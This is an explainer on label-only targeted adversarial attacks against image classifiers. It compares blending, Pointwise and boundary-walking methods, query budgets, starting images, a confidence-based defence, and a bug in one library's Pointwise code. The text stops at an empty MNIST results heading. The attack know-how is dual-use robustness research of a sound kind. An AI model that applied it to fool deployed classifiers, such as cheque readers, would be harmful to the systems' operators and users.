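# Pointwise and interpolation-based targeted attacks on image classifiers, compared with boundary-walking attacks

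## Targeted attacks that see only the label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". A targeted attack changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. This is hardest when the attacker can see only the label the classifier returns. In that case, attackers usually start with a real image that already gets the desired label, then alter it to look more like the image they want to disguise. Their methods differ mainly in how they alter it.

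### The problem

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector x with 3hw entries. The entries are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function f from such vectors to a finite set of labels. In practice it is a neural network that computes a score for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest score.

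*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that tiny changes to x can change f(x) almost at will. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, classified correctly, and altered them until the network labelled every one an ostrich. The root-mean-square change averaged about 0.0065 per value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They named such images adversarial examples. Random changes do far less, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits, with a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

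Their statement of the targeted problem is still the usual one. Given an original image x, which the classifier gets right, and a target class t different from f(x), find the image z that solves:

minimise ‖z − x‖₂ subject to f(z) = t and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every entry i

Here ‖z − x‖₂ is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of z and x. The condition on the entries keeps z a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the solution need not be unique and that computing it exactly is hard in general, so a practical attack returns an image with label t without proving that no closer one exists. The distance to that image is an upper bound on the smallest distance, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

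An untargeted attack replaces the condition f(z) = t with f(z) ≠ f(x), so any wrong label will do. The smallest untargeted distance is the minimum of the smallest targeted distances over all the wrong classes, so no targeted problem is easier than the untargeted one for the same image, and most are harder. How much harder depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The difference also matters to an attacker who wants a particular error. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in their competition proposal *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, give the example of a machine that reads a $10 cheque as one for $1,000,000. The attacker would profit from very few of the possible misreadings, and many would make the cheque unusable.

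Some papers test whether an attack finds an image of class t within a fixed distance ε of the original. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single entry, and reports the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Such a success rate cannot be converted into a typical L2 distance, or vice versa, which makes it harder to compare attacks across papers.

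### What the attacker can see

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network itself and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value in one backward pass. In a score-based attack, the network is hidden but returns its confidence in each class. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing pixel values slightly and measuring how the scores change, but this takes many queries.

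A label-only attack sees neither gradients nor scores. NIST calls such attacks decision-based, while *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls them hard-label and uses soft-label for attacks that see scores. Inside a region of images that share a label, a small change to the image returns the same label and gives no information about which direction leads toward the boundary. Small steps are informative only at the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes, and even there each query reveals only whether the image is still in the target class.

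Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, gave two reasons to study attacks that use only the predicted label. The first is that deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. The second is that a defender can disrupt gradients, for instance by adding non-differentiable elements, without making the classifier any more robust. This does not affect an attack that never uses gradients.

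An attacker may also have a surrogate model, a separate network used to guess which directions could work on the attacked model. White-box attacks on a surrogate often work on other models too, at least in the untargeted case. An attack that uses a surrogate is still label-only, because the attacked model returns only labels, but a fair comparison with attacks that lack a surrogate has to include this difference.

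### Counting changes and queries

Besides L2, the other distance that matters here is L0, the number of entries in which two images differ by any amount. Papers differ on what counts as an entry. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. An attack that works on single colour values naturally counts those instead, which can make the L0 distance up to three times as large for the same pair of images.

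L0 and L2 distance favour different kinds of change. In a Tiny ImageNet image, which is 64 pixels square, switching one colour value from 0 to 1 gives an L0 distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 1. Shifting all 12,288 values by 0.01 gives a similar L2 distance, 1.11, but the largest possible L0 distance. Only the first change is likely to be noticeable, as a coloured speck.

| Data set | Size in pixels | Classes | Colour values per image | L2 distance if every value shifts by 0.01 |
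|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 3,072 | 0.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 12,288 | 1.11 |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 3.88 |

An L2 distance means little without the image size. As the last column shows, the same small change to every pixel value gives an L2 distance seven times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge correct for this by squaring the distance and dividing by the number of values in the image before taking the median over images, so their figures are much smaller than plain L2 distances.

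A query, the unit of an attacker's effort, is one image sent to the classifier and one label received. The query budget is the most queries an attack may use on one original image. NIST calls reducing queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks and says that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, but it does not separate targeted attacks from untargeted ones. Yuan and colleagues evaluate targeted attacks at budgets from 500 to 5,000. These numbers are small compared with those in the table. With 1,000 queries, an attacker can test fewer than a tenth of the colour values in a Tiny ImageNet image one by one, and fewer than a hundredth of those in an ImageNet image.

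### Why the attack starts from a real image

The untargeted Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge starts from noise. It draws every pixel value at random and tries again if the classifier gives the result the original image's label. Starting this way fails for a targeted attack because classifiers do not assign noise images evenly across classes.

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, sent 1,000 images of Gaussian noise to each of four ImageNet networks. BN-Inception labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail" and VGG16 labelled 98.9% "doormat". ResNet50's labels were the most varied, but covered only six of the 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, four networks labelled all the noise either "cat" or "bird". A thousand images are too few to rule out classes that would appear once in several thousand, but an attacker limited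 to 1,000 queries would have used them all by then.

Even a large sample can miss most classes. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) used a million patterns, which were more like photographs than pure noise is because their wave-like components came from a fit to CIFAR-10 images. Depending on the network, between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes never appeared as a prediction. (The patterns measured 32×32 pixels and the networks had trained on 224×224, so I would not rely on the exact counts.) Adding noise to a photograph does not help either. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified practically every image as "bottle" once the added noise was strong enough.

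Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, call it "almost impossible" to reach a specific label by adding random noise, so they start from an image of the target class. Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an image helps. They took the difference between a reference image and the original, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved from the original in that direction, checking for the target label at 200 step lengths. On ImageNet, this reached the target class 10.12% of the time with reference images from that class and 0.52% of the time with images from unrelated classes. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 38.66% and 21.48%. All the networks in these experiments are convolutional designs from the 2010s, so there is little evidence about newer architectures.

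Even 10% may seem low for a direction taken from a real image of the target class, but the signs discard how far each entry has to move, so the path misses that image. The straight line from the original to the reference image starts outside the target class and ends inside it, so it must enter the class somewhere along the way. A real image of the target class therefore gives the attacker a guaranteed starting point, with at most one query needed to check its label.

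Starting from an image of the target class has two drawbacks. The lesser one is that the attacker needs such an image, though a photograph from any source will do if the classifier labels it correctly. The greater one is the image's distance from the original. According to *Copy and Paste* (2019), an attack that starts from the original image may use many queries before it finds the target class, while an attack that starts from an example of the class has the right label immediately but must then move a long way toward the original. Surrogate models can sometimes supply a closer starting image, but not always. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the final account of the competition, includes a report from one team whose surrogate-based attack often found no image of the target class. In those cases the team's program returned a training image of that class.

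Papers on these attacks use the term "target image" in conflicting ways. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge use it for the original image, which the attack moves toward, while *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses it for the image of the target class, where the attack starts. The terms "original image" and "starting image" avoid the confusion.

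### The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The competition behind the cheque example tested several of these attacks under the same rules. It ran in 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and had separate tracks for robust classifiers, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. The organisers ran the submitted attacks against the submitted classifiers, so that each side could adapt to the other.

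The organisers chose Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, as a compromise. Full ImageNet would have required too much computing power from participants, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people often struggle to recognise them. The organisers collected new test images themselves and kept them secret until the end.

An attack could send each classifier at most 1,000 queries per original image, after which the interface returned an error. Classifiers had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. They also had to be stateless, labelling each image without using earlier ones. Otherwise a classifier could have stored the clean images it saw before an attack and recognised altered copies of them. Both rules help the attacker, because an image that has received the target label keeps it and a classifier cannot react to a long run of similar queries.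 Commercial services do not have to follow either rule.

The score of an attack a was a median L2 distance, lower being better:

score(a) = median of ‖x − zₐ(x, m)‖₂ over all original images x and the top five classifiers m

Here zₐ(x, m) is the image that the attack produced from x against classifier m. With 500 secret images in the final round, the median is taken over 2,500 distances. If an attack produced no image of the target class, the organisers recorded a uniform grey image as the worst case, and AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* gives the penalty as the distance from the original to that image.

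Because the score is a median, an attack that fails on four pairs in ten but succeeds at a very small distance on the rest can beat one that always succeeds at a middling distance. The score also doesn't measure L0 distance, which puts any method designed to change few pixels at a disadvantage.

The organisers gave participants code for three targeted baseline attacks to build on. Their proposal had also listed a fourth, which relied on a surrogate model, but the final account doesn't include it. The interpolation attack blends an image of the target class into the original until the classifier's label becomes the target class. The Pointwise attack resets the entries of a starting image to their original values one at a time and keeps each reset that preserves the target label. The Boundary Attack takes random steps along the decision boundary, rejects those that lose the target label, and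 gradually moves closer to the original.

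## Blending a target-class image into the original

The interpolation attack mixes the starting image into the original, like a double exposure, and looks for the faintest mixture that still gets the target label. With x for the original and x_t for the starting image, the mixtures are

z(a) = (1 − a)x + a·x_t, with a between 0 and 1

z(a) is the original at a = 0 and the starting image at a = 1. Every entry of z(a) lies between the matching entries of two valid images, so z(a) is also a valid image. Since z(a) − x = a(x_t − x), the L2 distance between z(a) and the original is a·‖x_t − x‖₂. The attacker therefore only needs to find the smallest a for which the classifier labels z(a) as t.

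### Stepping and halving

A simple way to find *a* is to raise it from 0 in equal steps until the classifier's label becomes *t*. With steps of 0.001, this can take 1,000 queries, the full query limit in the Adversarial Vision Challenge.

Binary search needs far fewer queries than linear search. It starts with a low value of a at 0, where the label is not t, and a high value at 1, where it is. Each query tests the midpoint, which replaces the high value if the label is t and the low value if it isn't. This halves the gap each time, so ten queries locate the switch to within 1/1,024. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, offers both kinds of search for a related attack that fades an image toward grey, with defaults of 1,000 steps for the linear version and 15 halvings for the binary one.

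If the 12,288 colour values of a Tiny ImageNet original and a starting image differ by 0.3 in root mean square, the two images are 0.3 × √12,288 ≈ 33.3 apart. If the label switches at a = 0.6, the attack ends at a distance of 20.0 from the original, and ten queries are enough to find that distance to within about 0.03. The attack has then reduced the distance by 40% using 1% of a 1,000-query budget.

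A distance of 20.0 means a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per value, or 46 of the 255 brightness steps, so the second image is still easy to see through the first. Blending also changes every value where the two images differ, however small a is, so the L0 distance stays close to its maximum.

### Several crossings on one line

Binary search always ends at a crossing into the target class, but this is the crossing nearest the original only if the line enters the class once and stays there. This condition always holds for a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Its class regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it. With a deep network, the line may enter the target class more than once.

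Suppose the blends in the example get the target label when a is between 0.28 and 0.42, or at least 0.70. Binary search tests 0.5, finds another label, and discards all lower values. It ends at 0.70, a distance of 23.3, although a blend at a distance of 9.3 would have worked. Raising a in steps of 0.1 reaches the lower range on the third query, and a few steps of binary search between 0.2 and 0.3 then find where that range begins.

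A compromise is to start close to the original and lengthen the steps. Brendel and colleagues report that one team in the competition did this along directions from surrogate models, increasing the distance exponentially until the label changed and then refining it by binary search. This favours near crossings but can step over a narrow band. In the example, the band runs from 9.3 to 14.0, so doubling from 0.5 misses it by testing 8 and then 16.

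The blends may also pass through classes that are neither the original's nor the target. In a linear classifier, this happens when the target class's score overtakes the original class's at, say, a = 0.4 but stays below a third class's until a = 0.6. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, show such paths for eight randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images blended into various others. They point out that the first binary search may find a boundary between the target class and a third class, which they attribute to the heavy distortion of the images at that stage. Eight examples are too few to show how often this happens.

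A targeted search has to test whether the label equals t and treat all other labels alike, including third classes. Brendel and colleagues describe the competition's baseline as blending "until the classifier decision changes". Taken literally, that rule would stop as soon as the blend reached a third class and return an image with a useless label.

The same line can lead to different classes in different networks, which complicates the use of surrogate models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) starts from the direction between the original and an image of the target class t, and uses a surrogate's gradients to improve it. Because a direction that reaches t in the attacked model may miss it in the surrogate, the method sets the surrogate's target to whatever label the surrogate assigns slightly beyond the distance at which the attacked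 model switches to t.

### Low confidence at the crossing

Zimmer and colleagues base a defence on the classifier's confidence along the path, where confidence is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. They prove that confidence is at most 1/2 at the crossing, assuming that the probabilities of the original and target classes follow S-shaped curves along the line and that the two classes share a boundary.

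The bound needs neither assumption. At the point where the label switches to t, the target class ties with some other class for the highest probability. Probabilities sum to 1, so neither can exceed 1/2. The same reasoning holds if the label switches to t from a third class. But the bound applies only at the crossing, and the first few queries of a binary search may land far from it, where confidence can be high.

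Ordinary images usually get much higher confidence. After adjusting the networks so that stated confidence matched actual accuracy, Zimmer and colleagues found confidence above 90% for nine in ten correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four in five were above 50%. Their defence leaves confident inputs alone and disturbs the rest:

F(x) = f(x) if the confidence is at least τ, and f_D(x) otherwise

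Here τ is a threshold and f_D is the same classifier with a defense applied to its input first. The three defenses tested were adding random noise, cropping at random and resizing, and JPEG compression.

Random noise interferes with binary search, which relies on every answer being right. After a single wrong label near the boundary, the search discards the half of the interval that contains the crossing, and later queries cannot recover it. The final blend also barely belongs to the target class, so it may lose its label when the attacker sends it again. Stopping short of the boundary reduces this risk. In the Tiny ImageNet example, using a = 0.65 instead of 0.60 adds only 1.7 to the distance.

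The tests used two boundary-walking attacks, PopSkipJump and SurFree, with budgets of 20,000 queries on the CIFAR data sets and 40,000 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy here means the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial image within a set L2 distance. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PopSkipJump and one noise level:

| When noise is added | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
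|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 47% |
| When confidence is below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| Always | 82% | 71% |

The selective version raises robustness by 12 points and lowers accuracy by one point, but constant noise protects better. Each robust accuracy was measured on 100 images, so its standard error is about five points. Some other results are erratic. With JPEG compression against SurFree, for example, robust accuracy fluctuated between 36% and 83% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

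All these attacks were untargeted, so they provide limited evidence about blending toward a chosen class. On ImageNet, adding noise to every input lowered robust accuracy from 97% to 91%. Zimmer and colleagues explain that noise flips labels more easily when there are many classes, and any flip is a success for an untargeted attacker. A random flip rarely lands on one chosen class out of 1,000, so a targeted attacker would probably gain less from the noise.

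### Why the result stays far from the original

Even a perfect search finds only the best point on one line, and that line usually meets the boundary at a very shallow angle. Suppose the boundary of the target class is a flat plane at distance d from the original. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing into the target class, so that an image z gets the label t when n·(z − x) ≥ d. The nearest such image is x + d·n.

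The attack moves along a different unit vector, u, which points from x toward x_t. If θ is the angle between u and n, then n·u = cos θ. After moving a distance s, the attack has advanced only s·cos θ toward the plane, so it arrives when s·cos θ = d, which gives

s = d / cos θ

When cos θ is 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees, the attack returns an image 20 times as far from the original as necessary. In the Tiny ImageNet example, the blend is at distance 20.0, but there would be an image of the same class at distance 1.0. The root-mean-square change per value is 46 brightness steps for the blend and about two for the closer image.

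A cosine of 0.05 is only an illustration, but small cosines are normal in spaces with this many dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.009 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.003 for ImageNet. A starting image with a cosine of 0.05 therefore has more than five times the cosine of a typical random direction, but the attack still ends up at a distance of 20d.

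More queries on the same line locate the boundary more precisely but barely bring the blended image closer to the original. Going from ten halvings to twenty reduces the uncertainty in the boundary's position from 0.03 to 0.00003, while the distance stays at 20.0. The blended image is displaced from the original by d toward the plane and by d·tan θ sideways, parallel to it. At cos θ = 0.05, the sideways part makes up 99.75% of the squared distance. Boundary-walking attacks, which often start from the blended image, are designed to remove this sideways part.

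The distance d/cos θ is approximate because real boundaries curve. Near the original, the target region may bulge toward the line or away from it, so the crossing may be closer to the original or farther from it than d/cos θ.

### Choosing the starting image

The formula does not include the length of x_t − x, so with a flat boundary, two starting images on the same line from the original lead to the same blend, even if one is twice as far away. Only the angle matters, and the attacker cannot determine it without queries.

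Distance is still a useful guide for choosing the starting image, because the blend can never be farther from the original than the starting image is, and computing that distance requires no queries. Attackers therefore commonly pick the closest available image of the target class. Foolbox also has a routine that draws random images from a data set until it finds one with the required label. When the user supplies no starting image, Foolbox's version of the Boundary Attack blends in uniform noise, which is unlikely to reach a chosen class.

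An attacker can also try several starting images and keep the best blend. A full binary search takes about 10 queries per candidate, or 300 for 30 candidates. To reduce this, the attacker can first query each new candidate's line at distance D from the original, where D is the distance of the best blend so far, and run a full search only if that point is in the target class. If the candidates are in random order, only about four of the 30 will beat all earlier ones, so the total falls to around 70 queries. This shortcut can miss a better blend if a candidate's line enters the target class closer to the original than D but leaves it again before D.

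The gain depends on how much the angles vary. If the candidates' cosines range from 0.04 to 0.06, the results range from 25d to about 17d. Even a starting image with a cosine of 0.1, twice the usual 0.05, would leave the attack at 10d.

### Pasting patches instead of blending whole images

Leaving out most of the starting image can improve the angle much more. Suppose the difference x_t − x is spread evenly over the image, and the attacker keeps it only inside a region covering a fraction p of the pixels. The length of the difference is then multiplied by √p. If the region accounts for a share q of the movement toward the boundary, the cosine is multiplied by q/√p. A region with a tenth of the pixels and 80% of the movement would raise the cosine 2.5 times and reduce the result from 20d to about 8d.

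*Copy and Paste* blends in the parts of a picture that matter most to a classifier, such as an animal's eyes and nose. For several images of the target class, a surrogate network produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the label. Heavy smoothing and amplification turn each map into a contiguous patch. The program then scales and shifts the patches at random and blends them over the original to make 50 candidates. It tests these in order of distance from the original and keeps the first that gets the target label, usually within ten queries.

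An attack that starts from a patch starts closer to the original and has fewer pixels to change. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values, and the attack can leave all those outside the patch unchanged.

The experiment tested attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images, each with a random target class. Every run used a version of the Boundary Attack that favours smooth noise and concentrates on pixels that differ from the original. An attack counted as successful once its L2 distance fell below 25.89, which corresponds to about 0.05 per value.

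| Starting image and settings | Success by 500 queries | By 1,000 | By 5,000 | By 15,000 | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, attack retuned | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's 81% saving is measured between the first and last rows, so it includes the effect of the retuned attack settings. The new starting images alone saved 72%. The paper reports no run with the new settings and the old starting images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain depends on the patches. The surrogate, an Inception-ResNet, is also closely related to the attacked network. The researchers expect the smoothed patches to work across models and suggest that any segmentation method could replace the saliency maps, but they tested neither idea.

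Some pasted images met the distance limit before the Boundary Attack had changed anything, including a garter snake that worked on the first query. A fully opaque patch can meet a root-mean-square limit of 0.3 if it covers less than 3% of the image. A small L2 distance here can therefore mean that the attacker has added a small real object, which may be quite visible. The researchers argue that an image showing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier names the dog.

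### Starting points since 2025

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* also treats some pixels differently from others, but needs no surrogate. Its Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) finds the edges in the starting image with a standard filter and blurs them into a mask M, with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. It then moves each pixel toward the original in proportion to 1 − M, so smooth areas change quickly and edges change little. The steps grow by 10% after each query that keeps the target label, and this stage ends at the first query that loses it. In one example, 15 queries reduced the distance to the original by about 20%.

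TEA next picks small patches at random from the areas that still differ most from the original and moves them closer to it one at a time, with a weight that fades toward the edge of each patch so that no new outlines appear. After 25 failures in a row, it switches to CGBA-H, a boundary-walking attack. On 1,000 ImageNet pairs and four networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to cut the starting distance by 60%, while the next fastest attack needed 845.

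This lead shrinks as the budget grows. On ResNet-50, TEA's median distance after 1,000 queries was 41.1, against 52.1 for the best competitor. By 5,000 queries the two were level at about 18.4, and by 20,000 TEA with CGBA-H was at 4.0 and CGBA-H alone at 4.2. On a vision transformer, the related attack CGBA ended closer than TEA with CGBA-H, at 4.3 against 5.0. A better start thus saves queries early on but has little effect on the final distance of a long attack. The researchers leave masks based on texture or colour to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the early gain comes from using edges.

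Yuan and colleagues put more effort into trying many starting images. They vary each reference image with noise, rotation, cropping or colour changes, and turn each version into a direction made up only of signs. They then test each direction with one query, at the same L2 distance from the original as the varied image. If the label is not t, the program discards the direction, even though it might have worked at another distance.

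Variety among the candidate directions mattered more than their individual quality. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions derived from images of the target class. The share of directions that reached the target class was similar in the most uniform sets (38%) and the most varied sets (40%), but only 73% of the most uniform sets contained a working direction, compared with 98% of the most varied. Similar directions tend to succeed or fail together, so testing more of them adds little to the chance of finding one that works.

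With one reference image per attack, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for the best competing attack. With 30 reference images, it succeeded on 77.4%. The competing attacks were never given 30, so they might also get part of this improvement. These success rates are for an L∞ distance of 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, and the size of the gain may be different for blending.

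A better starting point cannot make up for a more distant boundary. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images with their correct labels, aims to increase the distance d to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, GuidedRay's success rate with one reference image was 5.7%, compared with 81.0% on the ordinary network.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* keeps the usual binary search to the boundary but uses prior information to choose a better first direction. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) blends images in the latent space of an image generator, where a short list of numbers, called a code, represents an image. It runs binary search between the original's code and a code for the target class, so the path through image space is generally curved rather than straight,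 and the d/cos θ formula does not apply directly.

Because the generator cannot reproduce the original exactly, the method adds the missing detail back to each generated image. That detail would distort a picture of the target class, so the method subtracts it from the target-class image before encoding. If the resulting code still misses the target class, the method corrects it with up to 50 steps of gradient-based tuning, which requires gradients from a surrogate model.

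## The Pointwise attack, which restores one pixel at a time

The Pointwise attack restores single values of the starting image to those of the original, so the number of changed values falls with each successful restoration. Blending instead moves every value part of the way back. Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced the Pointwise attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) to find out how few pixels an attacker has to change before a classifier misreads a handwritten digit.

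The original version is untargeted and has two steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, until the classifier gets the image wrong.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time. Set each back to its original value and query the classifier. Keep the reset if the label is still wrong, and undo it otherwise. Repeat until a full pass over the remaining pixels resets nothing.

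The targeted version starts from an image of the target class t and keeps a reset only if the label is still t. Foolbox's documentation page *Decision-based attacks* lists an option for supplying this image and recommends it especially for targeted attacks. If no image is supplied, Foolbox uses salt-and-pepper noise instead.

Let S be the set of entries that still have the starting image's value, and let z(S) be the image with those values in S and the original's values everywhere else. At first, S contains every entry where the two images differ, so z(S) is the starting image. The attack then picks an entry i from S and applies one rule:

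remove i from S if f(z(S without i)) = t, and leave it in S otherwise

Partway through, z(S) looks like the original sprinkled with dots from the other picture. Like a blend, it is always a valid image.

### What the result guarantees

Each successful reset makes S smaller by one entry, so the attack must eventually reach a pass with no successes. During this last pass z(S) stays the same, which means that the attack tests every remaining entry against the same image and fails each time. The final image therefore satisfies

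f(z(S)) = t, and f(z(S without i)) ≠ t for every i in S

Undoing any single remaining change therefore loses the target label. The last pass must try all the remaining entries, including those that failed earlier, because a reset elsewhere may have raised the target class's score enough for another reset to succeed. The proof also assumes a deterministic classifier, which the rules of the Adversarial Vision Challenge required.

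Despite this guarantee, the attack may not find the smallest possible change. Suppose an image gets the target label if pixels 1 and 2 are both changed or if pixel 3 is changed, and the attack starts with all three changed. If it tests pixel 3 first, the reset succeeds because changing pixels 1 and 2 is enough to keep the target label. Resetting either of those alone would then lose the label, and the attack never reapplies a change, so it ends with two changed pixels where one would be enough. If it tests pixel 1 or 2 first, it ends with only pixel 3 changed, so a random order gives the larger change in one run out of three.

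The loss can be much larger than one pixel. Take a flat boundary, where each changed value contributes a fixed amount toward the target class. Suppose one value contributes 10 units, 100 others contribute 1 unit each, and the label holds as long as the total is at least 10. Changing only the large value is enough. But in 90% of runs, an attack that visits the values in random order reaches the large one while at least ten of the small changes are still in place. The label holds without the large change, so the attack resets it and ends with ten small ones. Running the attack ten times in different random orders and keeping the best result would find the single large value about 65% of the time.

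The attack can also give each entry only one of two values, the starting image's or the original's. If the starting image is a photograph, these values may differ only slightly, and turning the entry fully black or white might push the classifier further toward the target class. Another image could therefore have the target label with fewer changes than any mixture of the two images.

### A binary search on each remaining value

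Resetting is all or nothing, so an entry that has to stay changed may be further from its original value than necessary. The second stage of the attack uses binary search to find a closer value that keeps the label. If a colour value is 0.2 in the original and 0.8 in the starting image, ten halvings locate the switching point to within about 0.0006. This reduces the L2 distance but leaves the L0 distance unchanged, unless a value returns all the way to its original.

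The gain from the second stage depends on the classifier and is very small if the boundary is flat. After the first stage, let s be the amount by which the combined contribution of the remaining values exceeds what the target label requires. Resetting any one of these values would lose the label, so each contributes more than s. Moving a value a fraction of the way back uses up the same fraction of its contribution, and all these movements together can use up no more than s. The fractions therefore add up to less than 1, so the second stage achieves less than one more full reset would, however many values are left.

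By contrast, the second stage can halve the L2 distance when a classifier rounds its input. Schott and colleagues tested two models that turn every pixel fully black or fully white, using a threshold of 0.5, before classifying the image. If the attack has changed a pixel from 0 to 1, it can bring that pixel back to 0.5 without changing the label, and it can do the same for every other pixel it has changed. For these two models, Schott and colleagues made the adjustment directly, after each attack had finished.

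### What the code does

Foolbox's documentation, including that of the current version, describes the attack as a binary search between the two images "for each dimension of the input individually". A dimension is one entry of the image array, which in a colour image is a single colour value, not a whole pixel. Foolbox's salt-and-pepper noise changes all three colour values of a pixel together by default. An attack that starts from this noise can therefore restore the red and green of a white speck and leave the blue unchanged, which turns the speck blue or violet. In MNIST, the data set of handwritten digits that Schott and colleagues used, each dimension is a whole pixel because the images are greyscale.

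Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019) implements both stages for MindArmour, another library of attacks. It flattens the image into a list and resets single values in random order. After each success it shuffles the list again and starts a new round, so it may retest values that have just failed.

Three of the default settings matter for a targeted attack:

- **Starting image.** The code first adds salt-and-pepper noise and waits for the target label to appear. If this fails, it reports failure and never begins the resets. A user who wants to start from a photograph has to supply a different starting procedure.
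- **Number of rounds.** The first stage has at most 1,000 rounds, and each restores at most one value. If a Tiny ImageNet photograph differs from the original in all 12,288 values, at least 11,288 are still changed when the first stage ends. The second stage has the same limit, so the one-change guarantee does not come close to holding.
- **Early stop.** Either stage ends once the squared L2 distance, divided by the square root of the number of values, is 0.01 or less. For Tiny ImageNet this means an L2 distance of about 1.05, at which some of the remaining changes may still be unnecessary.

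The second stage also contains an error. The code keeps one copy of the image for testing and another for the result. When a full reset fails, the code runs the binary search and updates the result, but leaves the original value in the test copy. The next test therefore has two values reset instead of one, and usually fails for that reason. If it succeeds, the code resets the second value in the result, although it has never sent that image to the classifier. It then reports success whatever the final label is, so confirming the result requires one more query with the finished image.

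### The number of queries

Each query can restore at most one value. To finish with k changed values out of n, the attack needs n − k successful resets, plus a failed test of each of the k values that stay changed. It therefore needs at least n queries, or 12,288 for a Tiny ImageNet photograph. In the worst case, each pass restores only the last value it tests, and the attack needs n(n + 1)/2 queries, or about 75 million.

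A budget of 1,000 queries therefore runs out long before the attack finishes. The table assumes that every query succeeds and that all values differ from the original by the same amount. Restoring a share p of the values then multiplies the L2 distance by √(1 − p).

| Data set | Colour values | Share restored by 1,000 queries, at most | Reduction in L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 32.6% | 17.9% |
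| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

In the Tiny ImageNet example from the last section, the starting image was at an L2 distance of 33.3 from the original. A thousand resets reduce this to 31.9, while ten queries of blending reduced it to 20.0. The differences between real images vary in size, and the attacker can see them without any queries. If they follow a bell curve, the 1,000 largest make up 39% of the squared distance, and restoring all of them would reduce the distance by 22%. Huawei's code does not use this information because its order is random.

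The early resets also reveal little about which values the target label depends on. In the example, blending could go 40% of the way from the starting image to the original before it lost the target label. If the boundary is flat, random resets can likewise restore about 40% of the values, or 4,915 of them, before they risk losing the label. Until then, almost any reset succeeds, whether or not the value helps the target class, so the tests begin to identify the important values only after the attack has used almost five times the competition's budget. Restoring 40% of the values also shortens the distance much less than shrinking every difference by 40%, because the remaining 60% keep their full size. The distance falls from 33.3 to 33.3 × √0.6 = 25.8, compared with 20.0 for the blend.

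Starting from noise takes far fewer queries on MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the noise that first fools a plain network typically changes 44 of them. Restoration then takes between 44 and 990 queries. Finding the noise can take just as many, since the older version of the noise attack tries up to 100 noise levels, ten times over. *Foolbox* (2017), the paper that describes the library, mentions searching for the lowest noise level that works.

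### Results on MNIST

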